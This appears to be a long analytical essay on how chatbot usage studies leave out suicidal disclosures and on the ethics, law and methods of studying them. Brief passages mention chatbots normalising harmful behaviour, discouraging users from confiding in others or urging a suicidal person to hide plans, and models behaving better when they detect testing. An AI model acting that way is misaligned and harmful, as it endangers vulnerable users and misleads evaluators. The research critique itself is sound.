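Anthropic followed its 2025 study of emotional conversations with *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists, sorted conversations by topic and purpose. At Microsoft, Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the company's general-purpose chatbot, Copilot, in *It's About Time*. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) then looked more closely at health conversations.

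| Study | Conversations | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, emotional use | About 4.5 million, April 2025 | Content creation, delusions, extreme use and, from most of the analysis, roleplay |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | 1 million, March and April 2026 | Conversations that did not ask what the user should do |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million, May 2024 to June 2025 | Under-18s, logged-out users, business and education accounts |
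| Costa-Gomes and colleagues, all topics | 37.5 million, January to September 2025 | Business and education accounts |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues, health | Over 500,000, January 2026 | The same accounts, and every topic except "Health and Fitness" |

### Filters on topic

Anthropic filtered its 2025 data by topic, removing content creation, such as stories and blog posts, because people in those conversations were using Claude "as a tool rather than as an interactive conversational partner". Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) adds that an early sample contained many requests for content such as advertisements for coaching businesses.

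Excluding content creation is sensible in a study of emotional exchanges, but it can remove disclosures written as fiction. Under the classifier's instructions, non-interactive stories count as content creation, but help with a personal letter to a friend does not. A farewell letter would probably have stayed in the sample, while a story about suicide that matched the user's own life would have been removed. Transluce found that chatbots often handle such stories badly.

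Anthropic also set aside delusions, calling them "a critical area for separate study", and extreme patterns of use, because it wanted to describe typical behaviour. It dropped roleplay from most of the analysis because romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of conversations, which it considered too few for rigorous work. Suicidal disclosures might also be too rare by that standard, since OpenAI estimated that they made up 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. But Anthropic did not exclude them for rarity, and it instructed its classifying model not to hesitate over "socially harmful or sensitive topics".

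The clearest filter is in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. In July 2024 its maintainers removed from the standard version every conversation that OpenAI's moderation service or a second detector had flagged as toxic. They moved the complete set to a separate version that researchers must ask to use. OpenAI's service flags self-harm as well as abuse, so this filter would remove many disclosures. A low count in the standard version may therefore reflect the filter rather than how often users disclose. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection, includes flagged conversations so that others can study safety.

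WildChat's filter could also affect Anthropic's and OpenAI's own research, because both companies used the dataset to check their classifiers. Neither specifies which version it used. Anthropic also checked its model on 100 conversations that users had shared as feedback. The model and human raters agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, but a sample of 100 would probably contain few disclosures or none, so that figure is little evidence of how well the model classified disclosures.

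### Definitions that miss a disclosure

For its 2026 study, Anthropic counted a conversation as personal guidance if the user asked what they should do in their own life. That definition would include "Should I tell my sister I've been suicidal?" but exclude "I can't do this any more", which may be the more urgent message but contains no question.

Anthropic then assigned each of the 37,657 guidance conversations to one of nine domains, such as relationships, career or health, according to its most prominent topic. The domains were broad enough to cover 98% of the conversations, but none was specifically for crises. If someone mentioned suicidal thoughts during a long discussion of their divorce, the conversation would probably count as relationships. Anthropic's list of the high-stakes questions it found included immigration, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt, but not suicide.

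The gap in Microsoft's health study is harder to notice. The study sampled only conversations classified under "Health and Fitness". In the topic list that Costa-Gomes and colleagues published in 2025, that topic covers medical concerns, while mental health belongs to "Personal Growth and Wellness". The health study used the same classification process, so if the definitions had not changed, it left out many conversations that were mainly about mental health.

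The sample still included some emotional conversations. Costa-Gomes and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Health*, classed 3.9% of it as "Emotional Wellbeing". That may not be the share of health conversations in general that concern mental health, though it could easily be read that way. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applied the same health categories to real ChatGPT conversations in four countries, and emotional wellbeing ranged from 1.8% in Nigeria to 17.2% in Brazil. The products and users differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of Microsoft's topic list, but it shows how much the share depends on which users and conversations a study samples.

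OpenAI's researchers sorted ChatGPT messages using a fixed list of labels. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A separate classification of the same messages labelled 11% as "Expressing", which HBS AI Institute's *Here's What People Actually Do With ChatGPT* describes as sharing feelings or roleplaying without seeking information or action. A disclosure could fall under either label or under health, so the published totals don't show how many disclosures there were.

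The research team never saw the content of messages. This protects users, but it also meant the researchers could not notice a subject they had no label for. The same scheme is still in use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* now includes figures for "Expressing" up to September 2026.

Researchers can also lose a disclosure before they assign any label. Microsoft's process replaces each conversation with a short English summary of its topic and intent, and the researchers group the summaries. The summary of a long conversation about insomnia might omit a passing remark about not wanting to wake up.

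### Groups too small to appear

Costa-Gomes and colleagues reported only the five most common subjects within each type of health conversation. For emotional wellbeing, these five had general names such as "Support for current emotional challenges" and made up about 75% of the conversations. The researchers did not describe the other quarter.

Microsoft could have found 1,000 conversations about suicide without the subject making its list. Emotional wellbeing accounted for 3.9% of about 500,000 conversations, or about 19,500, and the fifth and last subject on the list made up 7.3% of those, or about 1,400. Conversations about suicide may also have been counted under one of the broad subjects on the list.

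There can be a good statistical reason to require a minimum number of conversations per topic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat, charts average conversation length only for topics with at least 100 conversations, to avoid "unstable estimates from sparse or noisy labels". If disclosures made up 0.05% of conversations, a dataset would need 200,000 conversations to contain 100 disclosures. Few public collections have that many conversations from a single country.

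United Nations University reports that some of OpenAI's results had to cover at least 100 users, but this does not explain why suicide is missing from the list of topics. The minimum applied to the "clean room", where an outside company held the data and researchers could run only approved queries about users' jobs and demographics. It would prevent a detailed breakdown of disclosures, such as one by occupation, but the researchers could still have published a total.

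Clio, the tool behind Anthropic's studies, also leaves out very small groups to protect privacy. Suicidal intent still appeared in the 2025 results, so the subject can remain visible despite a minimum group size if the sample is large enough.

### Missing users and products

The Anthropic and OpenAI studies try to exclude children. Claude.ai requires its users to be adults, and United Nations University notes that OpenAI's study excluded under-18s. Adam Raine was 16, so such a sample would have left out his conversations if his account gave his age. Microsoft does not mention an age limit for its samples, but it excluded education accounts without giving a reason, which removes students who use Copilot through a school or university.

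OpenAI's study also left out people who were not logged in. Someone who wants to disclose suicidal thoughts anonymously has a reason to stay logged out.

According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which covers the Signals data up to December 2025, the company also excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and users who had opted out of letting it train models on their messages. Companies should respect users' decisions to delete conversations or opt out. But people may be more likely to delete conversations about suicide than others, and more likely to opt out if they discuss private matters. If so, the remaining data would understate how often people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No company has published a comparison of the excluded and remaining conversations that would test this, and perhaps none should, because it would require analysing conversations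 that users had deleted or opted out of having used for training.

Excluding business accounts matters less for counting disclosures, since people probably disclose more on personal ones. Products that other companies build on these models are a larger gap. A companion app may receive many disclosures, and none of them would appear in a study of ChatGPT, Claude.ai or Copilot.

### Outsiders who cannot look

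Outside researchers usually cannot check whether a company's categories hide disclosures. OpenAI lets anyone download its Signals statistics, but they contain only the labels that OpenAI chose. It also adds random noise to the published figures so that nobody can work out what one person wrote, and this noise distorts small counts more than large ones. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside teams study Claude conversations and publish findings it might dislike, but the teams had no access to the raw conversations.

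Outside researchers can instead ask people to donate their chats. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) draws on 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. A language model labelled every conversation for death or self-harm, with separate labels for grief, passive self-harm, active self-harm and ambiguous cases. The researchers used these labels to help choose conversations for closer analysis but did not report how many conversations received each one.

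The researchers did not explain why they published no rate for suicidal and self-harm disclosures. They warn that all their labels are exploratory and unvalidated, which would be a good reason to withhold a rate for something so serious, but they published rates for loneliness and negative self-focus from the same labelling step. The labelling model read no more than 2,400 characters of the user's text in each conversation, so it could have missed disclosures late in long ones.

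The survey that came with the donated chats also left out suicidal thoughts. Sehgal and colleagues measured depression with the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that omits the ninth question of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Researchers often choose the shorter version for remote surveys, where nobody is available to help a person who answers yes. As a result, the study could compare people by the severity of their depression, but not by whether they had suicidal thoughts.

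### Studies that kept disclosures in

These gaps are avoidable. Anthropic's 2025 sample left out fiction, delusions and extreme use, but it must have included some conversations about suicide, because the company found that suicidal intent was a common reason for Claude to push back in counselling chats.

OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal conversations in October 2025, a month after *How People Use ChatGPT*, which had no category for disclosures. The company could therefore detect and count them at roughly the time of its usage study. Stamatis and colleagues also counted disclosures in real conversations with Ash.

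Outside researchers have done similar work with conversations that people gave them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) includes rules for labelling self-harm messages. One label covers replies that explicitly discourage the user from self-harm, but not discussion of other people, figures of speech, or poems the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else. Rules this specific allow another team to repeat the count or challenge it.

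Companies seem to study suicide in safety research and other subjects in usage studies. Anthropic, for example, is working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should respond to users who disclose suicidal thoughts, separately from its usage studies. Safety reports give rates and test scores but include little about what else these users discuss or when they write. Usage studies have that context for nearly every other subject. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that conversations about emotional wellbeing increase in the evening and at night, when clinics are closed. Helplines could use a similar analysis of disclosures to decide when they need more staff.

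### Exclusion from clinical trials

Trials of mental health chatbots often have entry criteria that openly exclude suicidal people. In a 2025 trial in *NEJM AI*, Michael Heinz and colleagues tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. After four weeks, the symptoms of participants with depression who used Therabot were 51% less severe on average.

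The exclusion protected suicidal people, because half the participants went on a waiting list, and making a suicidal person wait would be hard to defend. But the 51% therefore cannot be applied to suicidal users. Even with the screening, staff monitoring the conversations stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. The trial tested a chatbot under staff supervision, which is not how most people use ChatGPT.

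*Conversational Medical AI* (2024) reports on Mo, a medical chatbot that handled part of an existing advice service run by the health insurer Alan. The study excluded people in distress after they had started writing. Of 1,566 conversations, 640 were out of scope because they concerned insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress that "required human intervention". Passing people in distress to a human was good care, but it means the results describe only the patients who remained. The paper does not break down the 640, so it is unclear how many were in distress.

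Researchers can include people at risk if the study gives those people something useful, as the 2019 trial of a short exercise on Koko's app did.

### What an average can hide

The 2025 finding most likely to mislead is Anthropic's report that people's language usually became slightly more positive during supportive conversations. Anthropic called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". It scored sentiment from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and compared each person's first three messages with their last three.

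Suppose that in 10,000 such conversations, 9,990 people improve by 0.05, and ten suicidal people get worse by 1.0, which is the distance from neutral to very negative. The average change is:

(9,990 × 0.05 − 10 × 1.0) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.049

Without the ten people, the average would be 0.050, almost the same as with them. Keeping disclosures in the data therefore does not help unless researchers also report them separately.

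In an appendix, Anthropic looked beyond the average and found that the most common result was no change and that large swings in either direction were uncommon. It is therefore unlikely that a large group got much worse, but if ten people in 10,000 did, they would hardly show on the chart.

Anthropic's way of measuring mood could also miss or misread people in this group. The analysis included only conversations with at least six messages from the user, so it would exclude someone who disclosed suicidal thoughts in two messages and then left. The model that scored sentiment also had instructions to ignore the subject and judge only the emotion expressed. In one example from the instructions, a person feels peace when thinking about death, and the correct rating is positive. This rule avoids confusing a sad subject with a sad person for most topics, but it could count a suicidal person's danger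 sign as an improvement, since the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention lists relief or sudden improvement in mood among its warning signs.

Anthropic acknowledges that it measured language in single conversations, not how people felt or what happened to them. Within those limits, the result is decent evidence about typical users, but not evidence that Claude is safe for suicidal users.

Averages can also hide poor referrals. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT recommended a health professional at almost the same rate to people with more severe depression (16.9%) as to others (16.0%). About 71% of the conversations behind this comparison concerned general health, where many questions need no referral, so the similar rates are weak evidence that ChatGPT does not respond to greater need. The two percentages might look much the same whether ChatGPT referred every suicidal user or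 very few.

Researchers could reveal such gaps with little effort by reporting how many conversations a classifier flagged for suicide or self-harm, and at which step those conversations left the sample. Clinical trial reports already include a diagram showing how many participants left at each stage.

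## Reasons for and against analysing disclosures

A company could produce the missing counts from conversations it already stores. It is harder to decide whether it should, because the people in those conversations wanted help and had not volunteered for a study. The answer depends largely on how the company plans to use what they wrote.

### Three uses of the same conversation

When someone tells a chatbot that they want to die, a classifier can detect the message immediately and trigger a banner as a safeguard. Developers can later use the conversation to improve the model, and researchers can include it in a published study or in figures that help clinics and helplines plan care. The safeguard may help the person who wrote the message, but these later uses mostly help other people, so the company can't justify them by that user's safety alone.

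Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, ran into this problem in 2022. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022), a founding board member, describes the board's decisions. The board let the charity's supervisors review conversations, and let the charity use texters' messages to train counsellors and rank incoming texts by urgency when too few counsellors were available. It then gave outside researchers access to records with identifying details removed, under contracts that barred them from trying to identify anyone. Finally, it made a similar agreement with Loris.ai, a for-profit company started by the charity's founder and partly owned by the charity. Loris used the data to develop software for customer service agents, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

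Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, and the charity ended it within days. EPIC (2022), a privacy organisation, had supported the charity's work with academic researchers but held that no amount of scrubbing the data could justify its commercial use. boyd had voted for the Loris agreement and now regretted it. Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that Loris last accessed data in early 2020 and had to return or delete what it held, and that the charity made no money from the arrangement.

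EPIC accepted the academic researchers' use of the data but condemned Loris's, although both worked under similar technical protections. Removing names therefore did not settle whether the charity had permission. This matters for chatbot companies because improving a model is also a commercial use, even when it makes the model safer for suicidal people.

### Consent

Messaging a chatbot is not agreeing to take part in research. Companies disclose many uses in their terms of service, but boyd wrote that accepting such terms is not consent and did not expect anyone in crisis to read them. Trujillo gives more weight to the charity's policy, which texters receive as a link and must accept before using the service. But someone who has to accept a policy to get help has little choice. Chatbot users may also not know what they are accepting. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*,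 Christakis (2026) found that chatbot providers do not adequately disclose when people may access conversations for purposes such as safety auditing.

Users care about the privacy of their chatbot conversations. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants considered these conversations more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages. Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the data, why, and whether the user had agreed.

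Three safeguards affected the ratings: telling users or asking their permission, anonymising the conversations, and removing personal details. The recipient (a hospital or a technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. This seems to conflict with the anger over Loris. But participants read 30 similar scenarios in a survey that took a median of 17.5 minutes, so some may have paid little attention to the recipient or purpose. None of the scenarios specifically concerned a suicidal disclosure.

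The safeguards also had small effects. Failing to tell users lowered the average rating of how appropriate the sharing was by about four points out of 100, and informing them scored almost the same as asking them first. When a hospital received anonymised conversations with permission and without personal details, the estimated rating was about 41, below the neutral midpoint. Giving clear notice therefore seems worthwhile, but a company should not assume that it makes most users comfortable.

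People with mental health problems want openness too. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. They ranked seven qualities in a chatbot's replies, placing honesty about uncertainty first, openness about the limits of privacy second and warmth last. About a fifth said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. If these users discovered that strangers had been reading their disclosures without telling them, some might stop disclosing to the chatbot as well.

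Requiring individual consent for every use also has drawbacks. A consent form is a poor response to someone in crisis, and people who later agree to share may differ from those who refuse. boyd argued that it would have been unethical not to use past conversations to train counsellors, because one person's experience could help the next. This argument is persuasive when the use is closely tied to the service and exposes nobody, but much weaker when a company wants to publish someone's words.

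A reasonable set of permissions would be:

| Use | Minimum permission |
|---|---|
| Running a safeguard | Clear notice before people disclose, including what may lead to human review or contact with others |
| Improving a model | Clear notice and an easy way to refuse, with a separate choice for conversations about suicide or self-harm |
| Publishing totals or informing care | Clear notice, a way to opt out, and approval from an independent ethics board |
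| Publishing a person's words or linking their chats to health records | The person's explicit consent as well as ethics approval |

Under these rules, the crisis banner would stay on for users who refused to let a company train on their conversation, and the company could not treat a user's acceptance of the banner as permission to publish.

### Health data and the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health information special protection, so a company generally needs the person's explicit consent or another specific exception to process it. A classifier that labels someone as possibly suicidal may create health data about them, even if they never mention a diagnosis. American law is less demanding. Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide screening tool is used in the US* explains that HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, covers specific organisations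 such as hospitals and insurers.

Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by using data that is already public. *Between Help and Harm* used only public, de-identified collections and considered consent and ethics approval unnecessary. Many institutions would agree, but some uses of a message can be unfair even if anyone can read it. The British charity Samaritans learned this from an app called Samaritans Radar.

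The charity Samaritans says it launched Radar on 29 October 2014 and suspended it nine days later. Radar searched the public Twitter posts of people its subscribers followed, and emailed the subscriber if it found words that suggested distress. The people it monitored had not agreed to this or been told about it. Some feared that bullies would use the alerts to find them when they were vulnerable, or that people would start censoring their posts and lose a supportive community.

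The UK's data protection regulator concluded that Radar had probably broken the law, in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. The regulator replied that people would not reasonably expect their posts to trigger an alert from a suicide prevention charity, and that the charity had probably processed sensitive information about their health. It also questioned the app's accuracy, citing media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine. Samaritans permanently closed Radar in March 2015 and deleted its data.

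The regulator objected mainly to singling people out and alerting others about them. A study that only counts disclosures does neither, so the letter is weak evidence that such a study would be unlawful. The EU regulation also has an exception for scientific research with suitable safeguards. Researchers have good reason to plan a study carefully and get legal advice in each country, but the law does not require them to ignore the subject.

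Facebook's suicide detection shows how much the law can change what happens after a disclosure. In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen (2017) announced that the company was expanding automatic detection beyond the United States but not to the EU. Over the previous month, the system had led to more than 100 wellness checks, in which emergency services visit a person to see if they are safe. A year later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in 12 months.

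*An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) described a limited version of the software for the EU. It could make posts about suicide less visible, or remove those that clearly broke the rules, but could not send them to human reviewers. It could therefore hide a suicidal person's post without anyone offering them help. In April 2022, after talks with the health department and the privacy regulator, Facebook's parent company, Meta, began sending detected posts from the UK to reviewers, but it still could not do so in the EU.

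The system also drew criticism in the United States. The legal scholar Mason Marks warned in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that police visits could lead to warrantless searches, violence and worse mental health. He judged the risks high and the benefits unclear. CBS News reported that the researchers John Torous and Ian Barnett wanted Facebook to meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent. Toomey replied in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy* that regulating the tool like medicine was misguided.

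Facebook kept the system, and Meta's *Suicide prevention* still describes alerting emergency services when the company sees an imminent risk. But the figure of 3,500 does not show how many people were in danger, or how many were better or worse off after the visit. Outside researchers with suitable access to the records could have answered some of these questions. A company that runs a safeguard this intrusive has a stronger duty to study its results than one that only shows a banner.

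### Stories that identify their author

A suicidal disclosure may mention a job, an illness, a divorce and the name of a town. No single detail identifies the writer, but together they might, especially to someone who knows the writer. Many people would be harmed more by a colleague or relative recognising their story than by a stranger learning their name.

Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, in *Chatbot Confessions*, examined 100,342 conversations that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini users had shared through links and that search engines and web archives had collected. Automated analysis found privacy risks in 8% of them. The rate was 2.5 times higher in long conversations than in short ones, and 60% of the private details in longer conversations appeared in the final quarter. The detector matched expert labels only 77.5% of the time, so these figures are approximate. They still suggest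 that someone who discloses late in a long chat may already have revealed a lot about themselves.

Software redacted personal details from the WildChat collection before it was published, but researchers still found private information in it. Full transcripts of suicidal disclosures could therefore identify some writers, even after names are deleted and the text is carefully edited.

The risk of identification is a strong argument against releasing transcripts, but a weak one against reporting how common disclosures are. Readers learn nothing about any one person's life from a total such as "2,000 conversations contained a disclosure". Researchers can also study transcripts without publishing them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* removed identifying details before analysis and did not release the full chats.

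### The duty to respond

If a researcher reads that someone intends to die tonight and can reach that person, doing nothing seems indefensible. Researchers can come across such messages unexpectedly. *Ethical Issues in Addressing Social Media Posts About Suicidal Intentions* describes a study of young people's general health habits, such as sleep, in which participants posted about suicide. The paper advises researchers to decide how they will respond before collecting data.

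The duty depends on when someone reads the message and whether they can find its author:

| | Live monitoring | Human review a month later | Analysis in which nobody can see who wrote what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible response | Contact the person while they are in danger | Check what happened next and act on any continuing danger | Fix a failure that affects a group |
| Needed beforehand | Trained staff, contact details and a response plan | A clinician to consult and a way to reach the user | A separate safeguard that works during the chat |
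| Main weakness | False alarms, unwanted contact and less honest disclosure | Help may come too late | Researchers cannot help an individual |

Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed guidance on live monitoring in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*. Their survey covered studies that follow participants through phones or wearable devices, and the respondents were scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with personal experience of suicidal thoughts. Of those who answered, 94.4% agreed that researchers should respond to a sign of imminent risk within 24 hours, and 72.2% wanted a response within 12. Contacting a high-risk participant directly also had 94.4% support. Respondents were evenly split on whether researchers should ask the police for a wellness check.

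A chatbot company would find it hard to defend even a 12-hour delay in responding to someone in immediate danger, because its classifier can respond in seconds. The experts were advising research teams, which might have no staff available overnight. Their advice on preparation is more useful to the company. It includes testing the technology, collecting contact details and telling participants what may happen if they report high risk.

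Monitoring can also distort the study. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* points out that contacting participants every time they report self-injury would defeat the purpose of observing it and might discourage them from reporting it. Researchers running *SIMON*, a four-week study of suicidal thoughts, chose not to respond in real time and instead repeatedly gave participants helpline details. They could not monitor the data continuously, partly because phones sent it only over Wi-Fi, and there was no agreed way to judge a person's current risk.

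Jacobson, Bentley and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical dilemmas posed by mobile health and machine learning in psychiatry research*, report that ethics boards may advise against asking about suicidal intent in anonymous online studies if nobody could intervene. Researchers then avoid a duty they can't fulfil, but participants are in just as much danger, and researchers learn less about how to help them. Nock and colleagues' panel preferred to send an automatic referral in anonymous studies, which offers some help without identifying the participant.

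When reviewers read a chat a month later, the crisis it describes has usually passed, so sending police to the person's home would rarely make sense. But the user may still be at risk, for example if they mentioned a future date or have kept disclosing since. Reviewers therefore need a clinician who can look at such cases quickly and a way to offer help through the product.

Someone who reviews a conversation later can also learn things that a live reviewer can't, such as what happened afterwards. When clinicians reviewed conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues found three about self-injury in which the user had not received the full crisis response. One of these users had received crisis resources a week earlier and received them again three days later. The reviewers still counted the conversation as a failure, but this context made it less alarming.

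If nobody can see who wrote what, researchers can't rescue an individual and have no duty to try, but they should still act on what they learn about the group. For example, if an analysis shows that the chatbot gives no referral in one out of 20 disclosures in Spanish, the company should correct this promptly, even though it can't find the people affected.

Critics could fairly object that a company might choose to analyse disclosures without identities so that it never has to help anyone. The company should therefore keep the research separate from the safeguard. A classifier and the model should already be responding to each user during the conversation, whether or not a researcher studies it later. Researchers can then work without knowing who the users are, because users' safety does not depend on the research. If the product has no working safeguard, the company should fix that before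 it starts a study.

### Harm from reading and publishing

Reading suicidal messages all day can harm the people who label them. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to content moderators who said their work had damaged their mental health. The settlement shows that employers should take the risk seriously, particularly when they use low-paid contractors who feel unable to refuse, but it does not show how harmful it is to read chats about suicide, because those moderators also saw images of violence and abuse.

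Research teams have tried to reduce the strain on annotators. For *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a collection of Chinese group chats, annotators had consultations before and after the work and regular conversations during it. For *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025), which labelled accounts of suicide deaths, the team held regular debriefings with an expert. These steps are sensible, but neither team tested how well they work.

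The most reliable way to protect reviewers is to have them read less. Stamatis and colleagues first screened Ash's conversations with a model, so clinicians had to read fewer than one in 20. Excluding disclosures from research would not spare everyone from reading them, since companies such as OpenAI already employ people to review serious cases. Better research might reduce that work by making the classifiers more accurate.

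Publishing disclosures carries a separate danger. In a 2020 review in the *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. A technical paper reaches far fewer people than news of a celebrity's death, but journalists may repeat its most shocking examples. A paper could also show readers which requests get around a chatbot's safeguards.

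Researchers can avoid most of the harm that publication could cause by leaving out methods, privately telling the developer which requests produced harmful answers, and describing failures instead of quoting them. *Between Help and Harm* limited its examples to the minimum needed for scientific clarity. Readers lose a little because they cannot check the wording themselves, but approved researchers could still examine it.

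### What simulated users may miss

The simplest reason to study disclosures is that a bad reply to one can do more harm than in almost any other conversation. For example, a chatbot that persuades a suicidal person to hide their plans may remove their best chance of help. A company should want to know about such failures even if they are extremely rare.

People at higher risk may also encounter more potentially harmful chatbot behaviour. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts said a chatbot had done at least one potentially harmful thing, such as making a harmful behaviour seem normal or discouraging them from talking to others. Among those with active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% said so, as did 19 of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. People with suicidal thoughts reported benefits similar to those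 reported by others, so a company that measured only satisfaction would miss the difference.

The survey relies on people's own reports and cannot show whether chatbots made anyone worse. People in greater distress may ask harder questions or remember bad replies more clearly. Researchers would need the conversations to find out, which is a reason to study them carefully without assuming that the chatbot caused the distress.

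The same survey compared chatbots' suggestions with whom respondents contacted, which tests of chatbot replies could not do. Almost everyone who had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support approved of it, but receiving one was not detectably linked to contacting a professional. A suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer was linked to about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person, though chatbots may have suggested friends mainly to people who already had supportive ones. Developers still have good reason to test whether naming a specific person works better than giving only a helpline.

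Preferences also varied with risk. Participants ranked six ways for a chatbot to continue after someone disclosed suicidal thoughts. Their rankings were converted to a score, with positive numbers indicating a preference for crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation. People without suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged 1.30, those with such thoughts averaged 0.54, and those with at least two signs of higher risk averaged 0.07. The highest-risk group was therefore almost evenly balanced between the two approaches and did not reject human help. A developer who asked only low-risk users would overestimate how welcome an immediate handoff would be to users at higher risk.

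Developers could try to learn these things from simulated users, who have no privacy to protect. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in about 1,000 conversations and found that simulations could make chatbots look more capable than they were. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same kinds of tasks. The simulators consistently gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not necessarily better at imitating people.

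Both studies concerned practical tasks, so the gap could be larger or smaller for people in distress. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later paper on Spring Health's suicide-risk test, acknowledges that it is unclear what clinicians should compare simulated chats with to judge their realism. Therapy transcripts are a poor guide because people are usually more direct with chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology notes that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave better. Analysing existing conversations with real users avoids that problem.

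Developers should still start with simulations, so they can look for faults before a suicidal person receives a terrible reply. But they need real disclosures to check whether the simulations are realistic.

### Evidence that only companies hold

The company that runs the chatbot is the only organisation with a record of most disclosures. The Center for Humane Technology argues that outsiders know how Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT developed only because his family found them and sued. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so it is not neutral, but its point holds whoever wins the case. The public should not have to depend on a bereaved family's lawsuit to learn how a widely used product responds to suicidal people.

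Users can donate their conversations to researchers, but donors may differ from people who would never share such private messages. Partnerships with companies can give researchers better data, but the company chooses its partners and can withdraw access. Researchers who depend on that access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company.

Sending full transcripts to many universities would make analysis more independent but create new privacy risks. A company could instead keep the conversations and answer questions that outsiders set. It should also agree in advance that it cannot block the results. Otherwise, users would bear the privacy risk while the company controlled what the public learned.

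### Fairness to people at risk

Excluding suicidal people from trials such as Therabot's can protect them, but doctors and developers then can't be sure whether the results apply to suicidal people. Nineteen of the 21 experts surveyed by Nock and colleagues thought researchers should not exclude anyone from a monitoring study solely because of a high risk of suicide.

Research with people at risk of suicide is possible. *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research* found 18 studies of online help for them, only three of which excluded participants because their risk was too severe. Half of the researchers who answered a survey had found it difficult to get ethics approval. None of the 15 who responded attributed an adverse event to their online programme. The sample is too small to rule out rare harm, and the researchers were judging their own work,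 but their experience does not support excluding everyone at risk.

Analysing existing chats also differs from running a trial because it doesn't expose anyone to a new treatment. People with suicidal thoughts already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and excluding them from a study won't stop them. It also makes anyone less likely to notice when the products fail these users.

People who have disclosed suicidal thoughts would carry most of the privacy risk of a study whose benefits might go to others, so they should help decide what researchers may do. In its letter about Samaritans' Radar app, the regulator noted that most of the people who tested the app had some connection to the project and that many wanted it to succeed. Samaritans later admitted that it should have consulted more widely. A chatbot company should ask people who have made such disclosures to review its plans before a study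 begins, including some who do not want their conversations used.

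## Ways to study disclosures while protecting users

People who have disclosed suicidal thoughts can only judge a proposed study if they know who will see their words and what researchers could learn from them. The main methods differ a lot on both points:

| Method | What researchers get | What stays hidden | Who controls it | Shows what happened to the person afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
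| Aggregate analysis | Counts and group descriptions | Individual chats and small groups | The company | No |
| Chats sent through a feedback button | Whole chats | Users who never press the button | The company | Rarely |
| Donated transcripts | Whole chats, sometimes covering months | Users who would not donate | Donors and the research team | Partly, if researchers ask |
| Patterns shared with an outside tester | Typical features of chats | Unusual chats | The company | No |
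| Secure access for approved researchers | Chats or answers to queries, inside a protected system | Whatever the rules exclude | Whoever holds the data | Yes, if users agree to follow-up |
| Yearly reports required by law | Totals | Missed disclosures and the quality of replies | Lawmakers choose the contents and the company does the counting | No |

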